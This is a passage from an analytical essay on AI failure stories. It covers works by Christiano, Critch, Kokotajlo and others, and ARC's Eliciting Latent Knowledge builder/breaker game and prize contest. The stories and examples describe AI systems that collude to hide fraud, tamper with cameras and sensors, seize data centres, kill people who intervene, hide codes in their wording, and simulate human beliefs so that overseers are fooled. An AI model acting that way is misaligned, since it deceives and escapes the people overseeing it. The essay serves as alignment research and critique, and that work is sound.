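### Moves that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky and other writers who expect a fast takeoff have a more fundamental objection. If an AI plans much better than people do, people can't work out how it would win, because anyone who could would be able to plan as well as the AI. They usually compare this to chess, where a beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. On this view, naming the winning move in a story adds nothing to the prediction that the AI wins, and it gives readers the wrong thing to guard against. Readers may also refute the move and conclude that they have refuted the danger.

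An introduction to AI risk from 80,000 Hours included a story in which, one day, everyone in the world suddenly dies. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it skipped the steps in between. The author replied that a sudden takeover is what one should expect in a takeoff that fast, and that any guess about the technology, such as the "hypnodrones" that an AI releases in the game *Universal Paperclips*, would almost certainly be false. The author thought slower takeovers far more likely, but had included the story because many people in the field disagree. An AI researcher who did fear a fast takeoff commented that including a few guesses would still make the story a better illustration.

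The best reply is that the objection applies only to the moves of a superior planner, which are a small part of most failure stories. People also have to decide what to train the system on, ignore or misread a warning, and give the system access to a bank account or a laboratory. Other people can predict those choices about as well as they predict anything else about institutions. The chess comparison supports this reply, because confidence in the result depends on the starting position. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may well lose to a decent club player. In a failure story, the starting position is what the AI can access, who is watching it, and whether they can still switch it off.

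This reply is stronger if takeoff is slow, because people would keep making important choices for years and a story could describe them. If takeoff lasts a weekend, a writer can say little about the weekend but can still describe the months before it, when people could still change what happens. Christiano's fifth reason therefore explains why fast-takeoff stories are short, but it doesn't show that they have to start so late.

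### What the writers did about it

Christiano tried two remedies in the 2021 story. One was to flag what is unlikely, by estimating that the story sits at the 10th to 20th percentile on alignment, society and the outcome. If the three were independent, a world at least that extreme on all of them would have a 0.1% to 0.8% chance. They surely are related, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, but the estimates still make clear that the story isn't Christiano's best guess.

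A later reviewer on LessWrong called the flagging virtuous and said it "helps prevent higher detail from being mistaken for plausibility." The reviewer also said the story had helped them picture and feel what some possible worlds would be like. They now thought something like it, though probably slower, was more likely than a disaster caused by a single misaligned research project. They may have had good reasons for this. But the experiments on imagination would predict the same shift despite the flagging, since the participants who explained a patient's suicide had also been told it was hypothetical.

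The other remedy is to list variants. Christiano described AI systems that generalise from training in different ways, including ones that behave well only to gain power, and considered transitions lasting from three months to 30 years. Hirt and Markman's experiments support this. Participants explained one or two hypothetical outcomes, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two reduced the bias, even when the second was not the opposite of the first, because people went on to consider further possibilities unprompted. The effect depended a good deal on whether the alternative seemed plausible.

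The variants have to end differently, though. Most of Christiano's lead to similar failures, so they should make a reader less sure how catastrophe would happen without making it seem any less likely. Given Tetlock's results, it might even seem more likely. The most useful variant is one Christiano mentions only briefly, in which takeoff is much slower and people have time to solve the problems. A full page on how they solved them would probably have improved readers' judgement more than another story of failure.

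Nanda's remedy is to reduce the story to its assumptions. For the classic case of an AI that seeks power, he listed four, mostly borrowed from Shah's summary of Carlsmith's report. They are that the system outperforms the best humans at some important tasks, that it makes and carries out plans, that it understands how gaining power would affect those plans, and that it sometimes has an incentive to gain power against people's wishes. A reader can check each assumption against a real system without arguing about details like hypnodrones. For example, Nanda wrote that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did not scare him much because it was not a planner.

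Tversky and Kahneman found that a similar step reduces the conjunction fallacy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. When they first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, only 31% made the mistake. When they also asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, 11% did. Estimating each condition separately seems to make people notice that the two together can't be more common than either one.

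The drawback is that a list of assumptions, like Carlsmith's six claims, gives a sceptic no particular event to question. But a list can make uncertain assumptions easier to notice. Nanda's list for inner misalignment runs from the fairly safe claim that many different settings of a neural network perform equally well in training to the claim that training will probably produce a network with the wrong goals. Nanda called that last claim "a total unknown". In a story, the author decides that it happens, and a reader caught up in the plot may not notice the assumption.

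## Did writing out the details expose hidden assumptions?

An author can build an assumption into a story without noticing it. To catch such assumptions in 2021, Kokotajlo checked his own story one year at a time as he wrote it, and the AI Impacts workshops had other people check an author's story.

### Checking alone and checking in company

Kokotajlo's year-by-year method stops an author from skipping the awkward years. To describe AI propaganda damaging politics in *What 2026 looks like*, he had to decide who uses it and how. In his story, political campaigns use polls to find which articles push readers towards a given opinion, then train AI to produce more like them. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

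Kokotajlo found the work hard. He had to invent things to get enough detail, and to keep them realistic he kept asking what would really happen next, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At many points he kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and had to move on. So he mostly discovered gaps in his expectations about the future, rather than false beliefs. The published text rarely marks these points, so readers usually can't tell which guesses he believed and which he settled for.

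Readers found other problems. The story treats the chatbots of 2022 as an amusing novelty, but the day after posting it Kokotajlo learned that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year. He had also written that most of America gets its news from sites like Twitter and Reddit, which Katja Grace said was probably an exaggeration, since many Americans over 40 rely on television, radio and print. Another reader doubted that the internet could split into territories so quickly, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably been too bold about how soon the Western right would have a complete set of its own online services. These mistakes are small and easy to correct, but none of them would have been visible in a vaguer claim such as "AI will make politics more polarised".

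Kokotajlo missed a larger assumption for two years. In the story, companies that stop their chatbots from talking about feelings end up with boring ones, and he expected the market to push these companies into a compromise. In October 2023 he wrote that he had missed an important inference, that a handful of big companies would control the best models and so face too little competition to have to give way. He thought he could probably have worked this out in 2021 by thinking longer and more carefully.

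Writing forwards also led Kokotajlo to an outcome he had not planned. His median date for the arrival of very advanced AI was then about 2029, but by the end of the story's 2026 an AI takeover seemed about to happen, and in his unfinished draft of 2027 it does. The two dates may not conflict, because a median has to allow for every possible delay, while a story follows one path and leaves most of the delays out. A reader suggested another explanation: the length of the steps affects the pace, so someone who wrote in two-year steps might tell much the same story and have it take twice as long. If so, writing year by year builds in an assumption about how much happens in each instalment. This matters beyond this story because Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he and his co-authors used a very similar method for AI 2027, his better-known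 later scenario.

AI Impacts had authors write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the objections subsided. The workshop invitation gave examples of the objections the organizers wanted. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In another, a commenter asks why and how twenty nations in a story would promise not to build a certain kind of AI.

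One person answered the invitation with a vignette in which AI-made ideologies take over universities and set off small civil wars. Society slowly recovers, which would be hard if the AI kept producing new ideologies. So the writer has the technology disappear, because its developers "didn't share it widely". The recovery depends on that explanation, and a critic could help the author by asking why nobody kept a copy.

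The weak point of this procedure is the rule for when to stop. Objections die down when a story has become realistic, but also when the critics get tired or run out of ideas. Authors usually answer an objection by adding an explanation, and every added detail makes the draft less probable. Critics who share the author's worries are also unlikely to ask why the AI in the story is misaligned.

### Christiano's story about sensors

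The best-documented example of readers questioning a story is the discussion under *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano posted in April 2021.

The story opens in a boom, with AI systems running factories, warehouses and shipping, choosing investments, and designing weapons and other AI systems. People can still follow what is happening, and many are making a lot of money. American defence officials no longer know what a war would look like, but their priority is to keep the boom going as fast as China's.

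Before long, people can't judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results, such as whether Amazon pays its shareholders and whether American cities survive the war games. Sometimes these results are misleading. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory and its auditors collude to report output that earned no revenue. In one war game, American drones let the enemy take a city after finding a way to make messages from the city indicate that all is well.

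People fix each of these problems. They penalise an AI system when a fraud comes to light later, they audit the auditors, and they add satellites and a hundred more cameras. These fixes teach the systems to avoid anything that will look suspicious, whether now or a year later. But all of this training rewards the absence of bad reports, and AI systems increasingly build the sensors and run the investigations that would produce those reports.

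For a time, watchdog systems also explain to people what they should be afraid of, and some of the warnings prevent real trouble. Later, nobody can tell a real warning from a bogus one. Some auditors say there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always find one but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would understand. People could still shut everything down for a while, but a country that did so alone would be giving up its military power.

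Finally, the AI systems tamper with or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and permanently replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The experts in the story aren't very surprised, because the only real way to improve the sensors had been for people to think of new kinds of trouble to look for, which they do slowly.

### What readers asked

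One reader asked why the story has no war. The reader expected rapid technological change to tempt some country to start one, for example if it learned to shoot down nuclear missiles. The reader also suspected that seventy years without a major war might be due to luck, or to a selection effect, since people can only look back on histories in which no war wiped them out. Christiano answered that he had mostly continued the recent trend. He accepted that the peace might be luck and that a war might come before the main events, but he was extremely sceptical of the selection argument. He added that takeoff would seem shorter than seventy years to the people living through it, which leaves less time for a war to start. The story therefore depends on the long peace lasting through enormous upheaval, an assumption Christiano defended largely by appealing to the trend the reader had questioned.

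Readers also asked why the AI systems don't expose one another. An inspection system could presumably earn a large reward by reporting a plot to seize the world's cameras. Christiano said the systems were not all on the same side, and compared them to the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King, which compete for customers. An informer would fail because people could not understand the evidence. The plot would have to be one that doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or new AI systems designed by other AI systems.

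This exchange, the most productive in the thread, showed that the plot requires people to be unable to follow an honest explanation, which is a stronger condition than AI systems being deceptive. Christiano conceded that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. He expected events to become that hard to understand eventually, but thought that by then AI systems would more likely have had time to solve alignment or help people change course. He also wondered whether the story's other assumptions, such as a takeoff lasting several years and a fairly competent society, ruled out the most plausible failures.

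A third question was why AI-written propaganda doesn't drive people mad long before the cameras fail. Christiano assumed that AI would also protect people from it. Automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender was aiming for. The reader asked how such a filter could distinguish a normal conversation about ethics from one in which an attacker's AI spends months steering someone towards a particular creed. Christiano answered that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to work, a defender with an equally good AI can predict its likely effect.

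The reader was not satisfied, because the message might contain a philosophical mistake that neither the recipient nor the recipient's AI could detect. Christiano replied that this was a different problem, since the events of the story take only a few years and people could put off the hard moral questions until afterwards. By then the discussion had exposed two assumptions, that defenders have AI as good as the attackers' and that moral argument can wait, but it had not settled either. Christiano thought the problem did not look especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilisation to handle. At one point the reader was asking Christiano for a concrete example of what the filter would say, while Christiano was asking the reader for a concrete example of the attack.

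The same reader asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to solve alignment, for instance through debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws. Christiano replied that they do, and that they trained the story's AI systems with methods like this or better ones, but he wasn't sure this would change the outcome. The reader suggested that he explain in the post what happened when they tried. The post says only that a huge amount of such work would be going on, that he hasn't discussed it, and that alignment may not be very tractable.

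The story depends most on the assumption that powerful AI assistants can't solve alignment in the years available. If they can, the catastrophe doesn't happen, yet the story never explains why they would fail. An account of even one failed alignment project would have given readers something to dispute.

Christiano conceded another point more readily. Someone asked why people in the story don't use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while they can still understand what is going on. He saw nothing infeasible about it and said it might be the easiest way to avoid this failure.

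### The Production Web

Christiano posted his story some months after writing it, once he had read a similar one by Critch. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine being responsible.

In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that lets software manage a company's staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their workers, with generous retirement packages, and switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods become so cheap that it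 is almost impossible to show in court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving human interests, people depend on them and can't shut them down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch told this story four times with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. The fastest version takes little more than a year and starts with a company trying to promote its digital currency.

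Varying a story's details is a third way to find assumptions, and arguably a better one than writing year by year or revising until critics stop objecting. If an author changes a detail and the ending stays the same, the ending didn't depend on that detail. Critch found that competitive pressure to produce was present in every version. He called it a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going no matter who carries out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

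Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough to stop such a process. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or find ways for companies and countries to cooperate more. Christiano disagreed. He thought AI posed other dangers, but that the failure in the Production Web would not happen if each system were trying to do what its users wanted.

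In a discussion under Christiano's story, Critch couldn't tell whether "outer alignment failure" in the title referred to each machine or to the whole economy of machines, and asked for a sentence naming one machine and saying why it was misaligned. Critch suspected that people expected alignment to be a sufficient technical solution only because they had left the concept vague. Christiano replied that every machine in the story was misaligned. In a Ponzi scheme, for example, the system that prepares the financial statements considers many wordings and picks one that will deflect the auditor, although it can predict that its user would object. Christiano added that the story was not about helpful machines whose efforts somehow combined into a disaster.

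The request for detail made the disagreement much clearer, but neither story can settle it. Critch varied which jobs the software takes over and how the banks respond, but in all four versions the companies' AI systems have objectives that conflict with human survival. Christiano's story has strong competition throughout. To find out which factor matters, someone would have to write the Production Web with AI systems whose objectives match what their users want. A board's AI adviser might then warn it that the company was helping to destroy the water supply, and the board might stop, or it might look at its competitors and carry on.

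Critch's post also contains a very short story that supports his position better. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its AI detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. No machine has a bad goal, and the outcome is the same whether or not a human gives the final order. Making the detectors more reliable would help, but so would ending the policy of answering threats with bigger threats.

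Shah, who summarised both stories for an alignment research newsletter, thought that removing either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate would make the stories implausible. He slightly favoured alignment work for technical researchers, but he expected each researcher's interest in one problem over the other to matter more.

### Seven stories side by side

By September 2021 there were enough stories for people to lose track of how they differed, and Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven of them. The seven included the stories by Christiano and Critch, the "brain in a box" (their name for the classic story in which one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else), and an account by Kokotajlo in which one AI pulls ahead in a world already full of AIs. They found that three questions were enough to tell the stories apart.

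| Story | Is there a sudden jump in ability? | How many AI systems take over? | Type of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy (Critch's fastest version) | Yes, over several months | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | No | Many | Outer |
| Production Web (slower versions) | No | Many | Outer |
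| *What failure looks like*, Part II | No | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | No | One | Outer or inner |

Three of the rows are identical, so Clarke and Martin drew a finer distinction by imagining training as a window through which an AI system sees what people want. In Part I of *What failure looks like* the window is wide, because people measure so much that the systems can't easily do anything terrible without it showing up in the measurements. Clarke and Martin put the chance that some humans survive at perhaps 50%. The window is narrower in the sensor story and narrowest in the Production Web, where the systems pursue only output, and extinction is the only likely end. Much of the difference between Christiano's and Critch's endings depends on how good the measurements are, which neither of them had specified.

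Martin wrote a second post, with Clarke's help, on the social and technical assumptions behind the same stories. In a fast story, nobody has time to react. A slow story has to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years despite visible accidents, so it needs strong commercial or military pressure and a series of bad decisions. But its AI systems don't have to be as capable, because they already run factories and drones by the time they turn on people, whereas the brain in a box has to take over the world starting from almost nothing.

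The slow stories also depend on what the post called hackability, which is how far people can correct AI systems by patching one fault after another. If patches always work, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, early and obvious accidents may frighten people into stopping. In the dangerous middle case, patches work until the systems become too capable, and by then people have handed a great deal over to them. Christiano's sensor story depends on this middle case. Martin thought outer alignment was heading for it unless there was a breakthrough.

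The two posts disagree about competitive pressure. The first says it probably has to be higher in the sensor story than in Part I of *What failure looks like*, unless AI progress is faster, because people have more accidents to ignore. The second says it is lower, because people cooperate more to fix the accidents. Both inferences are reasonable. Christiano's text doesn't specify how strong the pressure is, and careful readers who looked for the assumption reached opposite conclusions within about nine days.

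Martin also changed the assumptions to generate new stories, and one of them comes close to the missing test of the Production Web. In "Automated War", countries hand their defence to AI systems that faithfully pursue their operators' goals. The systems are bad at predicting one another, commit themselves to fighting over resources, and start destructive wars. But the operators could then order them to stand down, so Martin adds that the systems also fail to obey. That addition is some evidence for Christiano's side of the argument, because Martin set out to write a catastrophe with aligned machines and had to make them misaligned at the crucial moment.

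### Resolved, or only listed?

The second post identifies the assumptions but mostly doesn't evaluate them. It describes the future decisions of governments and companies as very hard to assess and doesn't try to assess them. On competitive pressure, it gives two conflicting analogies. Countries have refrained from using nuclear weapons in some wars where they might have helped, which suggests that people hold back from unusually dangerous technology. But countries have also kept burning fossil fuels for decades after the first warnings about climate change. On how powerful an AI would have to be to take over, the post contrasts the view that it would need a large share of the world economy with the case of Adolf Hitler, who had almost no resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later.

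A survey from August 2020 gives some idea of how much researchers disagreed before the stories of 2021 appeared. Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran it and published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the following June. They wrote to 135 people at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, along with some independent researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey asked these people, who already worked on the risk, to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to say how it had probably happened. The earlier surveys described in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* had asked hundreds of people with some claim to expertise in AI how likely a catastrophe was.

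Respondents gave probabilities for five scenarios and "other". The five were a sudden takeover by a single AI, the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

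Most of the "other" scenarios people described had no public write-up. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett saw both this and the disagreement as reasons to explore more scenarios in more detail, and cited the stories by Critch and Christiano as a good example. They also admitted that the disagreement might be hard to reduce, since it had persisted through several years of discussion. The survey ran before those stories came out, so finding out whether they helped would require surveying the same people again.

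One of the survey's results does suggest that researchers can change their minds once an assumption is made explicit. Of the respondents, 69% said they now considered the sudden takeover less likely than when they entered the field. In those years, critics such as Garfinkel, Christiano and Adamczewski had been questioning the assumption of a sudden jump in ability. The survey cautions that respondents may simply have come to expect some other catastrophe first. The critics also exposed the assumption mostly by argument, rather than by writing a year-by-year history.

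There is little record of the stories themselves changing anyone's mind. Kokotajlo corrected some facts and found gaps in his knowledge. Christiano said it was very plausible that thinking through stories would change his views on alignment, but in the thread he mainly explained how the story differed from views he already held. AI Impacts had wanted to check whether abstract views have plausible concrete versions. Clarke and Martin compared seven stories and explained what would have to be true for each to happen, but they did not reject any as implausible.

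Others have since drawn up their own lists, including DeepMind's safety team in 2022. *Solving the Right Problem* is a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute to review every published account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Its organisers say the field still lacks a consolidated overview, and that researchers and policymakers may be relying on unexamined assumptions. Their review begins with another catalogue, and they hope to reach agreement among researchers later.

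Researchers could test some of the assumptions from 2021 rather than having to agree on them. One is Christiano's claim that a defender can recognise manipulation as well as an equally capable attacker can produce it. A laboratory could have one copy of a model write misleading messages, have another copy try to pick them out from honest ones, and repeat the test with each new model to see whether the defender keeps up.

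## Can a failure story show that an alignment plan would break?

An author can make any plan fail in a story, so the failure is evidence against the plan only if some rule limits what the author may invent. In 2021 Christiano described a method of alignment research with such a rule, under which one plausible story is enough to reject a plan. He and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, then tried the method in public.

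### One plausible story as a veto

Christiano wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. His work alternated between inventing training methods and inventing stories about how they fail:

1. Propose a training method.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned system, or is too costly to compete with ordinary training.
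3. Add detail to the story. If the details contradict one another, or contradict something known about the world, drop the story and look for another.
4. If the story holds up, revise or replace the method and start again.
5. If nobody can find a story after trying hard, build the method and see how it works in practice.

Christiano's first example was training on human feedback. An AI system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system picks the plan with the best-looking video. In the failure story, it finds a plan that hacks the cameras, because a faked scene can look better than any real one. The same flaw is central to Christiano's sensor story. To check that the failure was plausible, he asked how such a plan could get past the people watching. The system might change some configuration files, opening a security hole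 that nobody recognises, and send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but he saw no contradiction in it, so he counted the method as a failure.

A second method, iterated amplification, gives the human judges AI assistants that point out consequences the judges have missed. It fails in a story where the system's picture of the world came from an enormous search that nobody can split into pieces small enough for an assistant to check. A third method, imitative generalization, looks for a picture of the world that people can understand and that predicts the videos as well as the system's own picture does.

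Christiano's story against this third method shows why the added detail is useful. The AI system simulates the world atom by atom. People given the same atomic model could predict the video too, but they couldn't tell from it which atoms make up a hacked camera. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano dropped that version. He then found that a coarser model, still much finer than the concepts people use, caused the same problem without the contradiction, so a researcher who had stopped at the first contradiction would have accepted the method too early.

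Christiano was looking for a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out, so one plausible story in which a method fails is enough to rule it out. Similarly, if a programmer promises that a sorting program never takes more than a second, one list that takes two seconds breaks the promise, however rare such lists are. Any single story is too improbable to be useful as a forecast, but it can still show that a method doesn't work in every plausible case.

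In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted such a strict standard because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expected to make faster progress by working on simple imagined cases than by waiting for experiments. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%.

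The obvious objection is that this standard rules out useful methods because of unlikely stories. Suppose training could plausibly turn out in a hundred different ways. A method that is safe in 99 of them fails the standard, just like a method that is safe in none, but a company that has to train a model next month would be foolish to treat the two alike. Some of the stories are also bizarre, since nobody expects a real neural network to simulate atoms.

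Christiano replied that real networks probably do some things that resemble the simple reasoning in his stories. He had seen no alignment method that works *because* networks are messy, so he doubted that a method that fails in the simple case would succeed in the complicated one. He also wanted experiments to go on alongside the theory, and put the odds at about even that theory would yield no big insight and only experiments would matter. So the veto shows that a method is not a permanent solution, but not that anyone should stop using it. Christiano and colleagues expected even some very simple approaches to have a place in practical work.

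Shah, who summarised the method for an alignment newsletter, raised the harder problem that one story seems to defeat every alignment plan anyone could propose, so it can't help a researcher choose between them. In this story, the designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and it does something terrible when the circumstance arises. Christiano answered that he starts from roughly this story, then asks which rule the AI learned and why that would lead it to kill people. He pushes for more detail a limited number of times before deciding whether the story is plausible. Shah accepted this but said he couldn't reproduce the judgement himself. This is a serious limitation, because other researchers will find it hard to trust a test that only its inventor can apply.

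### A round in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* turned the method into a game that other people could follow. A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI system, and a "breaker" describes a case in which the proposal fails.

The game is set in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they can't tell whether the actions protect the diamond or swap it for a fake. People could install more cameras, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a way to keep the system safe that doesn't depend on adding sensors faster than the AI can learn to fool them.

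Another approach is to get information about the tampering from the predictor itself. To predict correctly that the tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering in its calculations. The information is therefore inside the system, and the problem is getting the system to report it.

The builder first proposes adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and they know the right answer. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

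The breaker now describes a world in which this might fail. In it, the predictor and the human judges both reason with a Bayes net, a network of probabilities that shows which facts depend on which others. The judges' network has one entry for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has an entry for what is at each point in space.

The builder says that in this world the reporter should go through the predictor's points, find the diamond, and translate the result into the people's terms. This reporter is called the direct translator. The breaker responds with a different reporter, the human simulator, which looks only at the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

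Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions and people labelled all of them correctly. Both reporters score 1,000, so training on those scores doesn't favor the honest one. If people got ten labels wrong, the direct translator scores 990, while the human simulator still scores 1,000 because it copies their mistakes. Then a stronger AI takes over the vault and replaces the diamond with a perfect fake. The direct translator says the diamond is gone, but the human simulator says it is still there. If training has produced the human simulator, people will keep approving plans that fool them.

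The builder can still argue that the breaker's world is implausible, since real networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" replies that a network might reason this way about some things some of the time, and that a messier predictor would probably make honesty harder. The breaker wins the round because the story shows that nothing in the plan prevents training from producing a human simulator. It doesn't show that training would produce one, and the paper says it wasn't obvious which reporter would emerge.

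In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one, while an observer happens to check three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, which is what the builder wanted. So the breaker proposes a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter answers correctly in training, but it still misses an attack that relies on a property of transistors no human knows about.

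The builder then brings in AI assistants to extend human knowledge. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one to explain it. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold might need far less compute than one that could explain to a biologist why they fold that way. With the same amount of compute, the assistants would fall behind the system they are supposed to check.

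### A contest with 197 entries

ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC had received 197 proposals by the end. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

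Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, each entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had already posted. Winning a prize meant that an entry had done this, not that it had solved the problem. ARC then grouped about 90% of the entries into families and published a counterexample to each family.

For example, Sam Marks's prize-winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only slightly. In its scenario, a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen goes up faster with each attempt, in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't capture the movement. The vault hardly differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest reporter's answers should hardly change either, but a human simulator would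 switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely alters the list but can make it describe a very different world, in which case an honest reporter's answers would change a lot too.

The awards also suggest a partial answer to the objection about unlikely stories. Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so proposals that failed this way earned only an honourable mention. Other proposals blocked the simple codes. To defeat those, ARC had to imagine a reporter hiding information in made-up facts that nobody could check, such as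 events on the far side of the moon. Because ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, it gave those proposals prizes. It still rejected both kinds as solutions, but it paid more for proposals that could be defeated only by a stranger story.

The contest also gave mixed evidence on Shah's worry about judgement. More entrants than ARC expected independently arrived at ideas it had already considered, which suggests that outsiders could learn to play the builder. But ARC decided which counterexamples counted, so the contest gives little evidence about whether two independent breakers would agree.

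### What the stories changed at ARC

The vault story mostly illustrated a known flaw. Christiano and colleagues credited many researchers with describing similar problems over the previous ten years, and claimed mainly to have made the problem more precise. The hacked cameras were no surprise to anyone who had read about AI systems exploiting how people score them.

The search for counterexamples changed the plans of at least one person, Christiano. He had put a lot of work into iterated amplification and imitative generalization. After looking for ways amplification and debate could fail, he came to think the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked as intended. ARC's agenda followed from that conclusion. His change of mind should matter to a sceptic because he had been one of the main supporters of the plan he gave up as a full solution.

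The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. It next wrote a paper on what it calls the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, who had left ARC, returned as executive director in 2026. ARC is now trying to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of from tests.

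As an invented example, suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten million. A company that tests it on 100,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an alternative to random testing. ARC would estimate the failure rate from the structure of the network, then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's best results so far include a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random internal settings, with less computation than running them on samples would take. But training builds structure into the networks people actually use, and ARC doesn't yet know how to describe that structure in general.

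One part of the current plan responds directly to a worst-case story. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does with each input. If a network were scrambled like this, inspecting it after training would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In the contest, ARC had used the same kind of scrambling as a reason to reject proposals for spotting a human simulator by looking inside it. This is an example of what the critics object to, because ARC has taken on a harder task to guard against something ordinary training may never produce.

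The original question about the vault is still open. ARC uses the term "mechanistic anomaly detection" for a tool that could tell whether a scene looks good because it is good or because someone hacked the camera. But the idea is mostly on hold, and the researcher admits being unable to "even begin to articulate" how it would work.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses that there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so methods that a worst-case story would reject could, in principle, be good enough in most futures. He presents ARC as a backup for the other futures, and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Overall, he expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of takeover slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks ARC should know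 within 6 to 12 months if its technical bet is failing.

### Why a story needs both halves

Christiano's standard requires only that a failure be possible. Shah also wanted researchers to consider how likely it is, so he split a threat model into a development model and a risk model. In his talk, the development model indicates how likely the danger is and whether a proposed solution would apply to the systems people really build. The risk model indicates what a solution would have to do.

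| Threat model | How likely is this kind of AI? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|
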